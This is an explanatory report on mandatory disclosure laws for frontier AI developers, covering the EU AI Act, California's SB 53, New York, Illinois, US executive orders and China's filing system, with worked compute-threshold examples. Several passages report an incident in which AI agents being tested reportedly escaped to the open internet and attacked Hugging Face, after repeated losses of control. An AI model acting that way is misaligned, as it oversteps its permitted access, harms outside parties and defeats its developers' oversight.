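# Mandatory disclosure by AI developers: the legal mechanisms and the gaps in binding rules

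## What disclosure laws are for, and which ones bind AI developers today

Mandatory disclosure requires a company to give information about its products or conduct to the public or to an authority. Securities regulators have long used it to make companies report their finances. Legislatures now apply it to developers of large general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. As of December 2026, the European Union and California have disclosure rules in force for these developers. New York and Illinois have enacted laws that take effect in 2027. The United States has no such federal statute.

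### What only the developer knows

A developer holds facts about its models that nobody outside the company can observe. The simplest example is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under most of the new laws, this figure determines whether a model is covered. The developer can read it from its own records, but everyone else has to estimate it. The California Legislature recognised this difficulty in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which directs the state's Department of Technology to consider, whenever it reviews the law's definitions, whether anyone other than the developer could verify which companies and models fall under them.

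Test results also stay inside the company. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of AI laws, the episode led the White House to explore government review of the most capable models before release. Yet a US company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to make it public, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Developers also use models for their own research and software before customers get them, so a dangerous capability can be in use for months without a product launch that would make it public.

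Near-misses are even harder for outsiders to see. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California later sued. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face. Any reporting duty has this limit, because a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

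Governments want this information partly because they do not yet know what else to regulate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Disclosure lets a government act early with fairly little downside, because the reports give legislators evidence for later rules. This argument holds only if the reports are accurate and someone with the skill to judge them reads them.

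### From voluntary promises to statutes

AI developers first committed to disclosure voluntarily. In July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had promised to test their models before release and report publicly on what the models could and could not do. In May 2024, around the time of a summit in Seoul, leading developers (20 by CSIS's count) signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They pledged to publish safety frameworks, which explain how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models.

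Because of these promises, the large developers were routinely publishing safety frameworks by 2025. The California Legislature acknowledged this practice in the findings that open SB 53, but also found that not all developers reported in a way that was "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. New York's legislators adopted the same finding almost word for word a few months later. A company that has only promised to publish can choose its own format, leave out an awkward result or stop altogether.

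Before California passed its statute, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. After the veto, in September 2024, he asked three scholars to advise the state on what to do instead. In the resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) based their advice on the phrase "trust but verify". Under this approach the government lets developers design their own safety practices, on the ground that they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose what they do and lets others check it. The group found "systemic opacity" in the industry and named four areas where outsiders lacked information: how developers acquire data, how they handle safety and security, what they test before release, and what happens once people use the models. As remedies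 they suggested public disclosure, third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful events. They took no position on any particular bill.

SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it before the final text, so large developers need only summarise the extent to which third parties took part in their assessments. Looking back after a year, Singer, Bateman and colleagues conclude that California still needs stronger ways to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

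### The main instruments

The EU AI Act binds any "provider", meaning a company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market. Its heaviest duties fall on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a tier that normally begins at 10^25 training operations. These providers must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

The Act states those duties in general terms. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI sets out concrete steps for meeting them, including submitting a safety framework to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these providers, and reporting on each new model before it reaches the market. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act also binds providers that don't sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety and security chapter, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models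 and tracks the laws on them. Meta declined to sign, and a provider in its position has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", in the words of the Act.

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of frontier models, which are models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish risk assessments with each new model, and send summaries of the risks from its internal use of models to the state.

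New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. *Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026) rewrote the act before it took effect and created an office in the Department of Financial Services that can add reporting rules.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the Illinois Act). The act resembles the California law, but Illinois also requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, the first US state to do so.

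At the federal level, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a wider scheme for giving the government early access to models, and CSIS reports that participation is also voluntary.

### Five kinds of disclosure

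These instruments move different information to different people, and it helps to sort them by who receives what.

The government learns from a notice that a developer or a model exists. Under the AI Act, a provider must tell the Commission about any model that has reached the systemic-risk tier or is going to reach it. In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer will have to file a disclosure statement with its name, addresses, principal owners and contact persons before operating a frontier model in the state. Such a filing gives the regulator someone to contact but no information about the model's abilities.

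Published disclosures are available to everyone, including researchers, journalists and competitors. Examples are safety frameworks and the transparency reports that California requires developers to post when they release a new frontier model. A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. xAI sued to block that law and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Publication draws this objection more than any other kind of disclosure, so SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

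Some information goes to an agency in confidence. Large frontier developers in California send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment of their internal model use, by default every three months. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office. These summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Californians will instead get a yearly report of anonymised incident totals, starting in 2027. A developer can be franker in a confidential report than on its website, but the public then depends on the agency to notice a problem and act on it.

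With production on demand, an authority decides what information to request. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can require information from providers. In the United States, the demand usually rests on general investigative powers that are not specific to AI. For example, the California Attorney General announced a subpoena for the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Weeks later, in the complaint against OpenAI, the Attorney General dismissed the company's response to the state's subpoenas as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

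Direct access lets outsiders examine the model and produce their own evidence. The AI Office can request it for an evaluation, and CAISI gets it by agreement. None of the three state laws gives a regulator the right to request it. The Illinois auditors will see a developer's unredacted documents. They will check whether the company followed its procedures, but they don't have to test whether the model is safe.

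Developers write their own notices, publications and confidential reports, so the value of these documents depends on the developer's candour. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban is of little use unless someone can find out that a statement was false. To do that, an authority needs documents it has chosen itself, access to the model, or an employee willing to talk. SB 53 and the Illinois Act protect such employees from retaliation.

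### Promises, duties and enforceable duties

A disclosure rule is binding if a developer faces a penalty for ignoring it. A voluntary commitment carries no penalty of its own. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could pursue a company that misrepresented its safeguards, but it would do so for deceiving consumers rather than for breaking the pledge.

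A legal duty can exist for some time before anyone has the power to enforce it. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and for the next twelve months, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, describes, the Commission could neither investigate a breach nor impose a fine. That changed on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, order a provider to reduce a risk, withdraw a model from the market, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A proposal to postpone other parts of the AI Act, the so-called Digital Omnibus, has caused some confusion on this point. It concerns AI systems in high-risk uses and does not directly affect these powers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

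SB 53 has a similar gap. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must still post a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so. Its civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

SB 53 makes large companies' safety frameworks enforceable, which the Seoul commitments could not do. Once a developer publishes its framework, it must comply with it, and a breach can cost up to $1 million. But the developer still decides what the framework contains, so it can limit these obligations by promising little.

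The dates below come from the statutes for New York and Illinois, and from summaries by METR and the European Commission for California and the EU.

| Instrument | In force in December 2026? | Enforceable now? | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House (2023) and Seoul (2024) commitments | Voluntary, no legal force | No | None |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Yes, since 2 August 2025 | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through the AI Office |
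| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; signatories have had to follow it since August 2025 to rely on it | Only through the AI Act | AI Office, under the Act |
| SB 53 (California) | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | Yes, with penalties for large frontier developers only | California Attorney General |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No, starts 1 January 2027 | No | New York Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements |
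| Illinois Act | No, starts 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | No | Illinois Attorney General; state Emergency Management Agency for disclosure statements |
| CAISI testing agreements | Voluntary | No | None |
| US federal disclosure statute for AI developers | None exists | No | None |

An authority with enforcement powers may not use them often. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, officials call "technical compliance dialogues" with providers their first tool of choice and reserve their formal powers for cases where these dialogues fail.

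The European Union and California now have enforceable rules that require AI developers to disclose information, though people still often claim that no such rules exist. That claim was largely true of the EU and the United States in 2024. The EU had passed the AI Act, but its duties for general-purpose models had not begun, and the main American exception was an executive order by President Biden, since rescinded, that called for reports on very large training runs. US federal statute still has no disclosure rules specific to AI developers, who are subject only to federal laws written for companies in general. For example, a publicly traded developer must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but Merken and Scarcella found no general federal requirement to report dangerous model behaviour that has not yet done concrete harm.

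## Which developers and models the laws cover

The EU and the three American states all use training compute to decide coverage. The states' threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU's heaviest duties normally begin, so a model can trigger all of those duties without triggering any under the state laws.

### The EU's two lines

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do, without a numerical threshold. The European Commission added one in guidelines of July 2025. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) reports that a model qualifies under the guidelines if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that an earlier working paper had suggested 10^22.

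Even the higher figure covers quite small models. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the guidelines' eight reference models have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train. The test is a guide rather than a strict rule. A model that meets both conditions is only "indicatively" general-purpose, a Commission spokesperson says in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

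The Act's upper tier covers models with systemic risk. According to *Article 51*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a model belongs in this tier if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. A provider can still argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission then decides.

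The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds that the model has equivalent impact or capabilities. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* include parameters, training data, compute, benchmark results and numbers of users. None of the three state laws gives a regulator a comparable power.

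A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification is large. The guidelines set the threshold for the modification's compute at a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't know or estimate the original figure and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

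### Two tiers in California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws follow one template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, and their coverage tests match almost word for word. California's statute, copied in the AGORA policy database as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model must have broad training data, a general range of outputs and many distinct uses.

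A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins training such a model. Under the statutes, it is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Summaries of SB 53 often merge these two tiers. AGORA's summary, for example, lists transparency reports only among the duties of large frontier developers. The table separates the duties by tier. A duty appears in all three laws unless the table names a state.

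| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report with each new frontier model | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, contact details | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
| Critical safety incidents | Report them to the state | Nothing further |
| False or misleading statements | No such statements about catastrophic risk | No such statements about compliance with the safety framework |
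| Safety framework | No duty | Write it, publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Risks from internal use of models | No duty | Send the state summaries of any assessments |
| Employees who report dangers (California, Illinois) | No retaliation; notice of their rights | An anonymous internal channel |
| Disclosure statement (New York, Illinois) | No duty | File it and pay a share of the regulator's costs |
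| Outside audit (Illinois) | No duty | Hire an auditor every year from 2028 |
| Civil penalties for breaking the reporting and publication duties | None | Yes |

Revenue is a poor measure of what a company can spend on training. A start-up with billions from investors and few customers could train a model far above 10^26 operations and owe only the duties in the middle column. Because the laws use the previous year's revenue, a company whose sales pass $500 million in March does not count as large until the following January. The rule on affiliates does stop a big corporation from avoiding the upper tier by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no income.

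New York's original RAISE Act combined the 10^26 threshold with a test of more than $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. It also defined a large developer by compute. The 2026 amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test, which narrowed the upper tier, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

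The amended text from the New York State Senate also has two limits that California's law lacks. It applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research on AI models.

### Estimating a model's compute

Anyone who knows a model's size and how much text went into its training can estimate its compute with a rule of thumb:

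training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active ones.

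Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is 3.6 times the EU's upper threshold and 36 percent of the American one. A developer that put this model on the European market would be presumed to have the full set of systemic-risk duties, but it would have no duties as a frontier developer under SB 53 unless it had begun training a model above the American threshold.

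Later training can change whether the American state laws cover a model, because they also count the compute for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Fine-tuning is further training on selected data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that worked. Generating these attempts adds about two operations per parameter for each token, bringing the total to roughly eight.

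Suppose the developer later trains the same model on another 15 trillion tokens and then runs reinforcement learning over 10 trillion:

| Stage | Operations in this stage | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Original training, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Further training, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning, 10 trillion tokens | 3.2 × 10^25 | 1.04 × 10^26 |

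The model is now a frontier model in all three states, even though no single stage came near the threshold.

The statutes leave unclear whether some compute counts toward a model's total. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers. The definition does not clearly include the larger model's compute in the smaller one's total, so a distilled model could be very capable and still count as small.

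### How many Claude models reach the American line

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. The pseudonymous forum user backslashN, citing a clarification on social media by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, writes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the count includes reinforcement learning. The count therefore seems close to what the state laws measure.

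A regulator could not safely rely on outside estimates of training compute to decide which models the law covers, because the errors can be large enough to move a model across the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, had estimated that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but he now uses a figure about four times lower. He guesses that several Opus models fall below the American threshold and that the larger Mythos and Fable models exceed it.

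SB 53 may still cover Anthropic. The word "most" allows for some models above the threshold, and a single such model, finished or in training, makes a company a frontier developer. The company then keeps that status, since the definition includes anyone who "has trained" such a model.

The effect on individual models is larger, because a developer must produce transparency and incident reports only for its frontier models. SB 53 encourages reports of incidents with smaller models but does not require them. If a Claude model stayed below 10^26 operations by the statutory count, the law would not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report on it.

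The compulsory safety framework also needs to cover only frontier models. A developer may choose to include its smaller models, but the statute is unclear on whether the Attorney General could penalise a breach of that voluntary part.

The employee-protection chapter of California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model, so staff responsible for managing safety risks are protected when they report a danger from one of a frontier developer's smaller models. The corresponding definition in the Illinois General Assembly's text mentions only frontier models.

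McCandlish has argued that relying only on a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Outsiders can't easily check this claim. The attack might not have been reportable under SB 53 in any case, because most of the act's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage.

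### Why legislators chose compute

Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need, because it has to reserve the chips. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, uses this to justify early notice to the AI Office. A model's abilities can be tested only once the model exists, and the test may still miss some of them. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* acknowledges that a model's full range of abilities may become clearer only after it reaches the market.

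Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares most small companies and academic laboratories. California's legislators wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The industry already knew their threshold from President Biden's executive order on AI. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois law also mirrors the order's reporting threshold.

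Developers keep learning to do more with the same compute, so capable models could fall outside the law. IT之家 reports that McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that improvements made in 2026 triple what each operation achieves. If both guesses are right, a developer could now match that model with 10^26 operations. The law covers only models that used more than that, so the new model would fall just outside it.

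Some of the Claude models below the threshold had advanced the frontier, so Kaplan's statement considerably weakens the defense one could make that the threshold is meant to find the most advanced models and that developers will use the savings to build still stronger ones. That defense may hold for the very largest models.

### Models that compute tests can miss

California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might need further legislation. The requirement that a foundation model be general leaves another gap, because a model that only designs proteins would probably not qualify, however much compute it used and however dangerous its designs might be.

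The laws cover models that stay inside a company less fully than released ones. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic released data on three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report. The AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. SB 53 goes further, because it covers developers from the start of training and requires large ones to provide summaries of internal risks. But it doesn't require a public transparency report until the developer makes the model available to a third party.

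Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are hard to fit into these categories because many companies may change them. The EU exempts open-source models from some duties if they meet transparency conditions and do not pose systemic risk. The three state laws contain no such exemption for the original developer.

The laws are less clear about companies that adapt an open-weight model. SB 53's definition depends on how much compute "the person has used", which suggests that a company that lightly fine-tunes a very large model does not become a frontier developer. Illinois left those words out of its definition, so a court there would have to decide whether the original developer's compute counts toward the adapting company's total.

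Working abroad does not in itself exempt a developer. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a developer whose model ends up in someone else's European product keeps its duties under EU law unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market. New York's law covers any frontier model operating in the state, wherever the company trained it. If the company has no American office or assets, collecting a penalty would be harder than establishing that the law applies.

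### Changing the test

Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 training operations a starting point when it supported SB 53. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has proposed 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, and McCandlish says the change may affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. The proposal would lower the American threshold to match the EU's upper one, while the revenue test would still protect small companies. The threshold would probably need revising again before long, because better algorithms would reduce the compute needed to train a capable model.

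A spending test would cover well-funded start-ups that have no revenue. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would sort developers into tiers by spending. How well such a test works depends largely on which costs it counts. New York's abandoned test used the compute cost of a model, which falls when chips get cheaper or algorithms improve, so it would have had much the same weakness as a compute threshold. Those changes would be less likely to reduce a company's total spending on AI development, which auditors could also check against the accounts.

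McCandlish wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research. The EU can already classify a model by its tested capabilities, but a rule based on capabilities needs a measure that everyone accepts. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers voluntarily pace their work using limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. A law that used pretraining loss as its trigger would miss the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

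Designation avoids the need for a single measure, because the regulator can weigh several kinds of evidence and bring in one model at a time. However, a company with a borderline model could not be sure of its duties in advance. SB 53's review process asks officials to favour definitions that let developers know before training whether they will be covered.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions in the state's law by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, but only the Legislature can adopt them. The authorities in New York and Illinois will include recommended amendments in annual reports that start in 2028 and 2029. The European Commission can move faster because the AI Act allows it to change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

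## Notice and registration before training or release

The first thing a law can require of the developers it covers is notice, because officials cannot question companies or ask to test models they do not know about. The EU ties its notice requirement to a model's training compute, New York and Illinois mainly to the company's size, and China to whether a service is opened to the public. The United States also had a federal notice rule for a time, which in some ways required more than any of these.

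### The American rule of 2023

President Biden created the rule on 30 October 2023 by signing *Executive Order 14110* (2023). An executive order cannot by itself create new powers over private companies, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google would have to report on their future large models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023).

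Section 4.2 of the order applied to companies that were developing very large models or intended to. They had to describe the training they were doing or planning and how they secured it. They also had to report who held a model's weights (the parameters, which a thief would need to run a copy), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous. Provisional compute thresholds applied until the Commerce Department set its own, as Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* explains.

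In September 2024, the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, tried to make these duties regular with a draft regulation, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Every quarter, companies would have reported any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any very large computing cluster, including their plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The bureau would then have sent questions that companies had to answer, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The reports would have covered development work, cybersecurity and red-team results, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements on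 the Development, Acquisition or Possession*.

The reports on clusters would have given officials a second way to spot a large training run. The draft set the reporting threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the threshold for models, 10^26 operations, in 10^6 seconds, or just under twelve days. Real clusters achieve only part of their theoretical speed, so the run would probably take a few weeks. Officials would therefore have known which companies could train such a model within weeks, whether or not the companies had announced one.

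In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to make developers report to the Commerce Department, especially on safety tests. Neither the government nor the companies appear to have published any of those reports, so outsiders cannot tell how many there were or whether officials acted on them.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the instrument as Executive Order 14148, which rescinded a batch of earlier orders. Congress had never voted on the reporting duty, so revoking it did not require congressional approval. The Commerce Department had not finished its regulation, which would have been somewhat harder to remove because the department would normally have had to repeal it separately.

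The order's legal basis was also doubtful. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center, objected that Biden had based the reporting duty on a defense statute, even though worries about discrimination and lost jobs drove the order as a whole. The objection is weaker against the reporting duty itself, which the Bureau of Industry and Security justified by the need for AI that can withstand cyberattacks and that foreign adversaries cannot easily misuse. The revocation came before any court ruled on the point.

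Under Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, voluntary early government access to frontier AI models is to begin 30 days before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order explicitly rules out licensing or preclearance.

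### The EU's two-week deadline

The EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model meets the condition for systemic risk, which normally means crossing the compute threshold. *Article 52* sets the deadline at two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met".

A provider's two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can fall before training ends, because the period can start when the provider learns that a model will cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Suppose a provider reserves enough chips in February for a run of 5 × 10^25 operations that will start in March and finish in June. The model will not cross the threshold until some weeks into the run, but the provider knows in February that it will. The two weeks therefore begin in February, and the Commission could hear of the model months before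 customers do.

The notice can be short. It must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, usually an account of its compute. The provider does not have to include test results, since it may not have a finished model to test. The Commission gets those later, under the risk-assessment duties that follow from the classification.

A provider that thinks its model is an exception must submit arguments with the notification, based on the model's specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the upper tier.

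If a provider doesn't notify the Commission of a model, the Commission may still designate it after learning of it some other way. This is a useful backstop, but it works only if someone outside the company notices the model. Outside estimates of compute are rough, so the Commission may struggle to prove that a model near the compute threshold has exceeded it, though it can use its new powers to demand the records.

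When the Commission designates a model because of its capabilities or reach, the provider can request a reassessment after at least six months if it has new, detailed reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The public should also learn which models are in the upper tier, because the Commission must publish a list of them and keep it up to date. It must respect trade secrets in doing so, which could delay the entry for an unannounced model or limit its detail.

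### Company filings in New York and Illinois

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. Most of the statement is names and addresses, but the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) also requires private companies to name everyone who holds a stake of 5 percent or more, or has held one in the past five years. A publicly traded company must name only holders of 50 percent or more, and many large companies have no such holder.

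Illinois copied these requirements almost word for word in *Public Act 0538 104TH GENERAL ASSEMBLY*. Developers file the Illinois statement with the state's Emergency Management Agency and must renew it every year, while New York's statement goes to the new office in the Department of Financial Services and lasts two years. In both states, a developer must file again sooner if the information changes materially or the model gets a new owner.

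Each state also divides the cost of running its law among the developers that file, and Illinois can add any shortfall from earlier years. Neither statute sets an amount. Because only a handful of companies are above the revenue threshold, each one's share could be large for a filing fee, though still trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

A company that doesn't file, or that leaves false information uncorrected, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day plus any fees it owes. Over a year that comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The penalty is too small to deter a company with a strong reason to hide, but most will probably file because the statement has to include almost nothing they would want to hide.

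Both states will publish a list of the companies that have filed, without the contact details. The statement covers the company, not its models, so a developer that has filed once could start training five more models without telling either state. Under both laws, however, the statement must contain "all the information required" by the authority that receives it, and New York's office can also make rules, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It is unclear whether the office could use these powers to ask about individual models. California has no comparable filing.

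### China's filing system

China has the largest filing system, which began as a way to control what services show the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require filings for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The phrase is broad enough to cover most publicly available chatbots.

A provider of such a service must make two filings (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*). It files its algorithm with the central office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and the generative AI service itself with the CAC's office in its province. Older kinds of AI products that don't generate content, such as recommendation systems, need only the algorithm filing.

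The provider must also carry out a security assessment. Under TC260-003, a technical standard from 2024, providers had to check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The risks they had to look for included political content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. A regulator can learn from such an assessment whether a chatbot will repeat banned material, but can learn much less about whether the model could run a cyberattack or evade its developer's control.

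Companies that build an application on someone else's filed model only have to register with the local CAC office, and the national office does not review them again. Once a product is live, it must prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*.

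The number of filings has grown quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had recorded 64 services by December 2023 and 302 a year later (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025). The total reached 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026) and 1,245 by 31 October 2026, with a further 955 applications registered locally (CAC, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). The 133 services added in September and October included three that run on phones and one that imitates a human companion. Foreign brands also file, including Apple, whose AI service completed a filing for tablets and laptops in November, according to a headline carried by Yicai (*国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案*, 2026).

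GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing's authorities had completed filings for 216 models by February 2026 and had cut the average wait to two months, partly by giving companies individual guidance. A wait that long suggests that officials review what they receive rather than just record it, which makes the filing work more like a license than the EU's notice does. The CAC publishes the names and numbers of the services that complete the process, but not their security assessments, so the Chinese public can check that a chatbot has been through the process without learning what the regulator found.

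### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that it covers AI in sensitive uses, labels for generated content, and safety duties for "high-performance" AI. The EU's duties for systemic-risk models had already applied for more than five months, although officials called South Korea's safety duties a world first.

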